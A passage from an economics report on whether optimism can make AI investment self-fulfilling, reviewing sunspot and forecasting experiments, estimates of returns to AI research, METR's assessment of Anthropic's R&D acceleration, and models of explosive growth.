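Hiring 16 workers pays only if at least four of the other five firms do the same, so if two firms are pessimistic, the other four would have done better to be pessimistic too. With a different threshold, optimism could have spread more easily than pessimism. Duffy describes a bank-run experiment with a similar threshold, in which ten depositors reliably ran on the bank when waiting paid off only if at least 70% of them waited.

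Arifovic and colleagues think participants made separate forecasts for "high" and "low" announcements and revised them with experience. If the two forecasts start far enough apart, experience confirms the difference. If they start close together, both converge on the same level of employment and the announcement no longer has an effect. The practice periods created the initial gap, and the experiment does not show what people would have done without them.

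### Public and private signals

Fehr and colleagues did not train their participants. They had 288 students in Berlin play 80 rounds of a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Each player earns 200 points minus d²/50, where d is the difference between their numbers, so players earn the most by matching, whichever number they choose. The experimenters showed most participants random signals of 0 or 100, and used a quiz beforehand to make sure they knew that the signals did not affect their pay.

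Participants played in groups of six and were paired anew each round. In the table, a group is settled if at least four of its members used nearly the same strategy towards the end.

| Signals | Groups | Where they settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | All on 50 |
| One private signal each, the same for both players 62.5% of the time | 6 | All on 50 |
| One private signal each, the same for both players 90.5% of the time | 6 | Three on 50, two on 10 or 90 depending on the signal, one nowhere |
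| One public signal | 6 | All on the signal |
| Two public signals | 6 | All on the average of the two |
| One public signal, and one private signal each | 12 | Five on the public signal, two on 25 or 75 depending on it, one on 50, four nowhere |

Without signals, 50 is the natural choice because it limits the worst possible loss. A single public signal moved every group from 50 to the extremes, where players who failed to match could lose their entire payoff.

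Two groups followed private signals that matched about nine times in ten, although in theory such signals should have no effect here unless they match perfectly. This result matters for technology investment because investors often read similar news but rarely all see the same announcement. When participants had a private signal as well as a public one, however, a third of the groups never settled on a common strategy. An investor who hears several conflicting forecasts may likewise not know which one others will follow.

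People do not follow every public signal. In an experiment by Beugnot and colleagues, three players chose between "work" and "strike", and a random announcement named one of the two. Players earned more if everyone worked than if everyone went on strike, and working was also the safer choice. Fehr and colleagues report that the announcements did not produce a sunspot equilibrium and that play moved some way towards everyone working. In the economy of Arifovic and colleagues, however, trying for the better outcome was risky for anyone who did so alone. Investing in a new technology often carries the same risk, so arbitrary signals may have more influence there than in choices where one option is clearly safe and profitable.

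### Real shocks and changing fundamentals

A rumour was enough to bring down Merton's solvent bank, but depositors in the laboratory seem to need more than a rumour to panic. In a 2009 experiment by Garratt and Keister, which Duffy describes, five people each had $1 in a bank. In one version, those who waited received $1.50 if no more than two others withdrew, and nothing otherwise. No group ever panicked completely. The experimenters then sometimes forced a randomly chosen depositor to withdraw, without telling the others it was forced. Panics became more common, especially when people could see earlier withdrawals before deciding again. As in Marimon and colleagues' experiment with alternating generations, a real disturbance helped start the self-fulfilling behaviour.

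Other experiments have tested the argument from global games, including one that Duffy describes, published by Heinemann and colleagues in 2004. Groups of 15 chose between a safe payment and joining an attack on a currency, which paid off only if enough people joined. The weaker the economy, the more a successful attack paid and the fewer attackers it needed. When everyone knows exactly how weak the economy is, there is a middle range in which either everyone or nobody might attack. When each person observes the economy's weakness with a small private error, in theory there is a single cutoff beyond which everyone attacks.

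Participants used cutoffs whether the information was public or private, but their cutoffs were closer together when it was public. They also attacked more readily than the theory predicts. People may therefore let fundamentals guide them even where arbitrary beliefs could decide the outcome, which favours Frankel and Pauzner's view over Krugman's. But the experiment included no sunspot, so it does not show whether participants would have followed the fundamentals or a sunspot if the two had conflicted.

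### Forecasts that are almost self-fulfilling

Beliefs can also drive prices for a long time in a market with only one equilibrium. Cars Hommes, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, has studied this with co-authors in learning-to-forecast experiments. Participants only predict a price, and they earn more the more accurate their predictions are. A computer calculates the actual price from their average forecast.

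Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues compared two laboratory markets in 2009. Under positive feedback, the price was 20/21 × (average forecast + 3), so higher forecasts raised it, as in a stock market. Under negative feedback, it was 20/21 × (123 − average forecast), so higher forecasts lowered it, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more. Both formulas included a little random noise, and the rational forecast was 60 in both markets.

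With negative feedback, prices soon reached 60 and stayed close to it. With positive feedback, participants' forecasts quickly converged on the wrong price, and most markets swung slowly above and below 60. If everyone forecasts 70 under negative feedback, the price is 50.5, and an error of 19.5 is hard to miss. Under positive feedback, the same forecast produces a price of 69.5, so participants are off by only 0.5 even though the price is 9.5 too high. If they then forecast the last price, the market takes about 14 periods to get halfway back to 60. If they extrapolate trends instead, the price can overshoot.

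This is the straight-line economy of the first section with a slope of 0.95 instead of 0.6. It has one self-consistent forecast, but a wrong forecast can come almost true for many periods in a row. So even if investors' optimism seems to be confirmed year after year, they cannot conclude that the economy has a second, faster equilibrium. In similar asset markets, participants who both forecast and traded produced larger bubbles and crashes than those who only forecast. When experimenters let such markets run much longer, prices eventually tended to return to fundamental value.

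Hommes and others have also run experiments on economies with a great many equilibria. The economy in Arifovic, Hommes and Salle (2016) had infinitely many, some of them chaotic, but participants reached only a steady price or a two-period cycle. *Learning in a Complex World* (Hommes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result in every market. Benhabib and Farmer's model also allows infinitely many paths, and people might find only the simplest of them.

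### Language models as participants

*When Machines Meet Each Other* tests whether AI systems form expectations that come true. Fifty agents running on GPT-5, a 2025 language model, each forecast how many of them would pay to join an activity that became more valuable to each agent as more others joined. When the agents had no record of past rounds, their forecasts typically missed the equilibrium by 6.7 participants if this network effect was weak and by 14.0 if it was strong. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. When prices moved steadily in one direction and the agents could see a long record of past rounds, the errors fell to about 2 and 5 participants.

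Each additional expected participant raised actual participation by only 0.25 or 0.75, so there was only one equilibrium at each price. The experiment therefore tests whether the agents can find a self-consistent forecast, but not whether an arbitrary signal could make them choose between two equilibria.

### From the laboratory to technology investment

The sunspot experiments show that people can coordinate on an arbitrary signal if it is public and they understand it in the same way. The experimenters designed their markets to have several equilibria, so the results cannot show that the AI industry has more than one.

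The stakes were also small. Participants in the experiment by Arifovic and colleagues earned about $23 to $26 for 70 minutes. In the sessions that paid for profit, each participant lost about 16 cents a period when the group coordinated on low employment rather than high employment. In the sessions that paid for accurate forecasts, they lost nothing. A company deciding whether to build a data centre has far more reason to investigate the technology before following others. It may also be more afraid of investing alone.

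Participants saw the result of each decision at once and could reverse it in the next round without penalty. They sometimes needed two or three rounds to reach high employment after the announcements changed. If each round took as long as building a data centre, the delay would be two to six years, and the companies that invested first could run out of money before then. The laboratory economies also had no capital that remained after participants reversed their decisions, so they do not test Caballero's argument that a temporary mistake can leave a permanently larger capital stock.

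Groups of six or ten are perhaps more realistic than they look, because a few large companies do much of the spending on AI data centres. But the participants could not talk to each other, while those companies can sign long-term contracts and announce their plans, so they have less need of an arbitrary signal.

Uncertainty about payoffs could make a forecast either more or less powerful than a laboratory signal. The students in Berlin knew exactly how their pay depended on their choices and that the signal was irrelevant. Investors who mistake a forecaster's guess for news may follow it even if they do not expect others to. But students who saw a signal of 100 could follow it by picking 100, whereas a company cannot work out how many chips to buy from a forecast that machines will match people by 2030.

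## Measurement: returns to research effort in AI

The experimenters in those studies set the payoffs, so they knew how much each participant's return depended on what the others did. Nobody knows this for the AI industry. Economists have instead started to estimate how much progress laboratories get from doing more research, and whether AI systems that help with research could keep progress accelerating.

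### Three things called "returns"

In discussions of AI, people use the word "returns" for at least three things.

Scale economies arise inside a single firm. A $1 billion training run costs $100 per user if the model has 10 million users, but $10 per user if it has 100 million. A large AI company can therefore have lower average costs than a small one.

Returns to research, as before, compare the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort.

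Sunspot models depend on how total investment affects each investor's return, not on either of these. If other people's investment did not affect your return, you would have no reason to care whether they were optimistic, so an irrelevant signal could not change what you did.

A firm can have large scale economies without any such effect. If it uses its low costs to undercut smaller rivals, its expansion lowers the return on their investment. Scale economies can help make optimism self-fulfilling when firms' products are complements, as in *Growth Cycles*.

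High returns to research do not produce the effect either. Even if they led to self-sustaining acceleration, progress would keep speeding up whether or not investors expected it, so such acceleration is not sufficient for a sunspot equilibrium. Investors might even have less reason to follow one another, since a laboratory that expects its rivals to improve very quickly may decide that its own models will be obsolete before they earn anything.

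It is not necessary either. Expectations can affect which outcome occurs in *Growth Cycles*, where growth is steady in both the slow and the fast state, and in Krugman's model, which has no technical progress.

Returns to research still matter for whether forecasts come true, because they help determine how much progress extra investment produces. When returns are higher, investment driven by optimism produces more of the expected progress.

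### The idea-production equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With slightly different letters, it is

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−h).

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how much it improves each year, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much more a laboratory discovers in a year if it puts in more effort. It is below one if, for example, additional researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent h measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

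Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ/A^h. This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so that λ times the growth of effort equals h times the growth of efficiency. Rearranging gives

returns to research = λ/h = growth of efficiency / growth of effort.

This is convenient because λ and h are hard to measure separately, while the two growth rates are easier to measure. If λ and h are both 0.5, returns to research are 1. If a laboratory then kept its effort fixed, the growth rate of efficiency would halve each time efficiency quadrupled. To keep that growth rate constant, the laboratory would have to quadruple its effort as well.

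Discoveries alone could sustain an acceleration only if h were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others that found the opposite in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. They report similar conclusions for software and AI algorithms from *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Eth and Davidson (2025). The history of software therefore gives little reason to expect acceleration from human research alone. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do some of the research, since Erdil and colleagues wrote before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

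In the extreme case, AI systems do all the research, and the same chips can run twice as many of them whenever efficiency doubles. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than h, that is, if returns to research exceed 1. Much of the debate about an "intelligence explosion" is therefore about whether this number is above or below 1.

### Measuring the two growth rates

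Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much a model should have improved from additional computing power, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, and both methods have the same weakness, because the remainder includes everything else that improved. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered training text. If so, some of the apparent return to research is a return on data spending, for which Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any figures.

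Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ a lot. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that it tripled each year in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold improvement a year, and Ho (2026) estimated a tenfold one. Such estimates have become harder to make because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much computing power they have used for models since 2024.

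Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. This assumes that a company minimises its costs by shifting money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress. Under that assumption, an input that takes 30% of the budget has an elasticity of 0.3. But if the company is wrong about what works, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the inputs' actual productivity. For example, if a laboratory bought too many chips because its forecast was too optimistic, this method would overstate how productive chips are.

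Staff at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Researchers' salaries are, by one estimate, about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share held for research as a whole, and staff doubled each year while computing power grew 3.3-fold, effort would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both effort and efficiency, so their estimate of returns to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

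They have no data on what laboratories spend on AI systems that do research, which is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding systems internally had risen 100-fold in six months. The formula also assumes that efficiency has been growing at a roughly constant rate. If effort has just jumped and discoveries have not yet caught up, dividing efficiency growth by effort growth underestimates the returns to research.

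### Progress that depends on scale

Efficiency may not have a single growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the rate depends on the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues take figures from that work showing that pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the better algorithms need more chips than the laboratory has. Doubling T instead raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. In this case, AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving algorithms without making models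 more capable.

Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they were building larger models every year. If they ran out of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Past progress may therefore understate what research could achieve with a fixed amount of computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu studied another way computing power could hold back research. A researcher who has ideas twice as fast gains little if the chips needed to test them are already busy. How much this matters depends on whether laboratories can substitute researchers for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu examined how laboratories responded to changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings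 inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power, or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the chips, or both.

A shortage of computing power would weaken the loop in which AI systems accelerate progress by themselves, but strengthen the one that runs through investors' expectations, because progress would depend more on money for chips.

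### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The last response is the best measured. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, each doubling of computing power is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, an elasticity of 6.5 (6.5 × ln 2 = 4.5). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. This assumption fails if progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found it does.

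With returns to research of 1, the condition requires the remaining response to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this response, so they make a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released together with Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed experienced programmers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Dividing the log of this fourfold gain by 16 points gives ln(4)/16 =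 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the whole loop is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

When efficiency doubles, the index rises by 4.5 points and research effort rises by about 48%. Research effort would have to rise by 100% to keep the acceleration going without more people or chips.

A loop below 1 can still have a large effect. As in the straight-line economy, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If a forecast led laboratories to add 10% to their other research inputs permanently, algorithmic efficiency would eventually be about 24% higher, compared with 10% without the loop, but its growth rate would return to where it was. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at the same pace, the loop eventually makes capabilities grow 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, and then the growth rate stops rising.

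### What would reverse the verdict

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the loop to reach a strength of 1.

| Input | Value used | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1 | 1.8 |
| Annual growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| Annual growth of research effort | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | 11.5 |
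| Rise in research productivity | 4-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Index points over which it rose | 16 | 9 |

Some published estimates fall outside these limits. The next table holds the gain per index point at 9% and varies the two growth rates used to calculate returns to research.

| Annual growth of algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if effort triples each year | Loop strength if effort doubles each year |
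|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale) | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 10-fold (Ho, 2026) | 1.18 | 1.87 |

Ho's tenfold estimate alone would reverse the verdict. It is much higher than the others, but it is also the most recent.

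The productivity figure is probably too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if every technical employee instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

Other evidence points to smaller gains. In a METR survey of technical workers published in May 2026, respondents put their gains at a factor of 1.4 to 2. Spread over the same 16 points, these would give a loop strength of only 0.14 to 0.28. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that the code is as good and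 as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if eight times the code meant eight times the research, loop strength would reach only 0.84.

Research also needs computing power, so making staff more productive raises research effort less than proportionally. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold rise in labour productivity increases effort by about 60%. This adjustment lowers the loop to 0.19.

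The strongest reason to think the loop's strength may be close to 1 is that 9% is an average. Early models added little, so most of the gain must have come with the later ones. If the whole gain came in the last nine of the 16 points, the loop had already reached a strength of 1 over those nine points. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response has been rising and say their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation also takes its 16 points from Opus 4.8 and its productivity figure from Mythos Preview, so it measures the two changes between different pairs of models.

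### Growth spurts

Even a loop above 1 may not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, and eliminating it would reduce the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the computing power used. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

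In an experiment that Cunningham and three co-authors published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but people's returns diminished much more slowly than the agents' did. If this pattern is general, each doubling of the number of AI agents doing research will add less than the one before.

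Progress could also accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without spreading to the rest of the economy. This would be enough for the loop in which AI improves AI, but it may not be enough for investors, who need customers to find the models more useful.

### A calculation with the opposite result

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published a month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, finds that AI progress probably meets the conditions for accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It divides this progress into two kinds, each of which has to meet its own condition. "Capability" is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do.

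The estimated return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so the data are consistent with returns above or below 1 in both cases. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80% of the paper's random draws.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the two papers treat AI's contribution to research. *Efficiency vs Capability* treats greater efficiency as an increase in the number of automated researchers, so if each needs half as many chips, a laboratory can run twice as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from engineers' reports that doubling efficiency raises research effort by less than half. Their approach describes laboratories in which AI mostly assists people. The approach in *Efficiency vs Capability*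 fits better if AI does whole tasks alone, and it may become the more relevant of the two as automation spreads.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both calculations use outside data to estimate what happens inside laboratories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, was able to study one laboratory, Anthropic, from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

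METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

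METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mainly helped people with their research and seldom contributed entirely by itself.

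The result depends on which models METR included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it added models that Anthropic had not yet released. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The period from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which progress may be faster than on other tasks.

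### Can progress double with a loop below one?

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, so METR's finding need not contradict the calibration. In the long run, a loop of strength s makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as without it, so a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which implies a strength of 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast.

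This calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. If it is still speeding up, the loop is stronger than 0.44 and could be above 1, in which case the pace would keep rising after it had doubled. One measurement of the current pace is not enough to distinguish these cases, but several measurements over time could be, if they showed whether the acceleration was levelling off while the numbers of people and chips kept growing at their previous rates.

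Employees' reports suggest that it has not levelled off. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, these figures imply a second doubling in productivity, which would put the loop above 1 if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher on the index.

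According to Infobae, METR considered these reports very weak evidence because they came from quick polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The gap between a twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in the pace of progress supports METR's view. Either employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or computing power for experiments limits what their extra productivity can achieve. In either case, the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation probably overstates the rise in research effort too.

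METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

The acceleration surprised well-informed people. In August 2025, METR reported that AI experts saw a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters an 8% chance, of a threefold acceleration in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) by 2029. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it harder to explain the acceleration by a belief that everyone shared. Optimism could still have played a role, since the companies and their investors may have expected more than these forecasters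 did.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

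According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, METR had seen records of algorithmic efficiency, computing power for training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. These are close to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues, who need them for their calibration, had asked AI companies to publish. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore read METR's estimate of the acceleration but cannot use the internal data to recalculate returns to research or check whether the loop is near 1.

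Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

### A threshold that a forecast can meet

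Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, the company must see, or expect to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

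Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version was less certain and called it plausible that research overall had more than doubled in speed. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

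In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic first wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

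METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement are different kinds of evidence, although both refer to a doubling. METR estimated how fast models had improved up to October 2026, including some unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement relies partly on models that do not exist yet, and it appears in a document that investors use to decide whether to buy the company's shares. If they believe it, the company can raise money more cheaply and buy more chips.

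## Measurement: the funding loop, spillovers and shortages

An AI company that raises money on a forecast can buy chips before it has the customers to pay for them. If the forecast proves accurate, revenue from customers replaces money from investors. Better models bring in revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips help produce better models. This funding loop can run on revenue alone, even if nobody is optimistic. Beliefs could also determine how fast it runs, but only if investment by some companies raises the return on investment by others.

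### From better models to more chips

Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish enough detail, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A company that kept those proportions would spend more than half of each extra dollar on computing. The amount of computation a dollar buys has also doubled roughly every 2.5 years.

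The link from capability to revenue is less secure. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a language model with a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A company that kept selling the same model would have to sell at least nine times as much each year to maintain its revenue, so in practice it has to keep improving the model.

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment over the past year. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, so outside investors have to cover the difference. Their funding depends more on forecasts than payments from existing customers do.

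### When growth becomes explosive

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration put the loop in which AI improves AI at 0.56, holding the supply of chips constant. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the funding loop. They find that growth is explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if technological and economic feedback are together strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. The technological feedback is that AI makes research more productive, and the economic feedback is that higher output pays for more research.

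With only one kind of research, the condition takes a line of algebra. As before, let algorithmic efficiency A improve by R^λ × A^(1−h) a year, where R is research effort. Suppose that a 1% rise in A increases research effort by τ% because AI does more of the work, and by φ% because higher output pays for more chips and staff. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ(τ + φ) − h), which rises with A if

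λ(τ + φ) > h.

Dividing by h gives returns to research × (τ + φ) > 1. If returns to research are 1 and τ is 0.56, the funding loop's contribution, φ, must exceed 0.44. If staff account for a third of research effort, τ is 0.19 and φ must exceed 0.81.

If computing accounts for the other two-thirds of research effort and efficiency triples each year, that would require laboratories' computing power to grow about 2.1-fold a year in the first case and 3.8-fold in the second. The actual requirements would be somewhat lower, because extra chips would also train better models. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This is between the two requirements, but not all the money that bought those chips came from better algorithms.

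In Davidson and colleagues' model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI might speed up chip design, for example, and better chips might speed up AI research. Sectors that could not accelerate alone may therefore accelerate together. Suppose that, after allowing for diminishing returns, the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the chip loop a strength of 0.4. Growth becomes explosive if the effect of software on chip research, multiplied by the effect of chips on software research, exceeds (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12, so two effects of 0.35 each would be enough.

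This helps explain why a little automation outside software can matter so much. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity, where the equations give infinite output, within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

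The date of the singularity is sensitive to small changes in the strength of the loops. In the one-sector version, suppose efficiency initially triples each year. The singularity comes after about six years if each 1% rise in efficiency increases its growth rate by 0.15%, after 18 years if the increase is 0.05%, and after three years if it is 0.3%. No economy can produce infinite output, so the date is best read as an estimate of when something outside the equations must limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and political restrictions as candidates. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, whereas Anthropic's employees told METR that AI still mostly assists people.

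### Who decides how much to invest

In the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, output finances research. If research gets a fixed share of output, this year's output determines this year's research, and each starting point leads to a single path. Nobody in such an economy acts on a forecast, so whether growth explodes does not depend on what people expect, and expectations cannot be self-fulfilling.

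*GATE*, which the research organisation Epoch AI built to simulate the same cycle of investment and automation, does let investment depend on the future. One benevolent planner chooses how much the economy saves and how much it spends on chips, research and other capital, to maximise the present value of consumption. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the structure of AI markets. But a single planner has nobody to coordinate with, so if two paths were both self-consistent, the planner would take the better one.

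Two optional parts of the model make the planner more like real investors. The first makes the planner undervalue research, which lowers investment, but there is still only one decision-maker. In the second, the planner is unsure how much computing power automation will take and revises this belief as results come in. A planner who was too optimistic would invest more and bring automation forward, which is amplification in the sense used earlier, but this optimism would not change how much computing power automation actually takes.

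Both models can show that feedback is strong. Testing whether that feedback could produce multiple equilibria would require replacing the planner or the fixed share with separate companies, each deciding based on what it expects the others to do. The result would depend on whether the companies' investments are complements or rivals.

### Where one company's investment helps another

The case for complementarity is strongest between companies at different stages of production. In late 2024 and early 2025, the main bottleneck in making AI chips was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the packaging that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could supply. TSMC expanded during 2025 and the bottleneck eased. Companies that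 ordered chips late in the year probably benefited from capacity that TSMC had built in response to earlier customers' orders.

Something similar may be happening in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the lithography machines, at the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. Their spending will create a spillover if those lines serve everyone, but rivals will gain much less if the contracts reserve the output for whoever paid.

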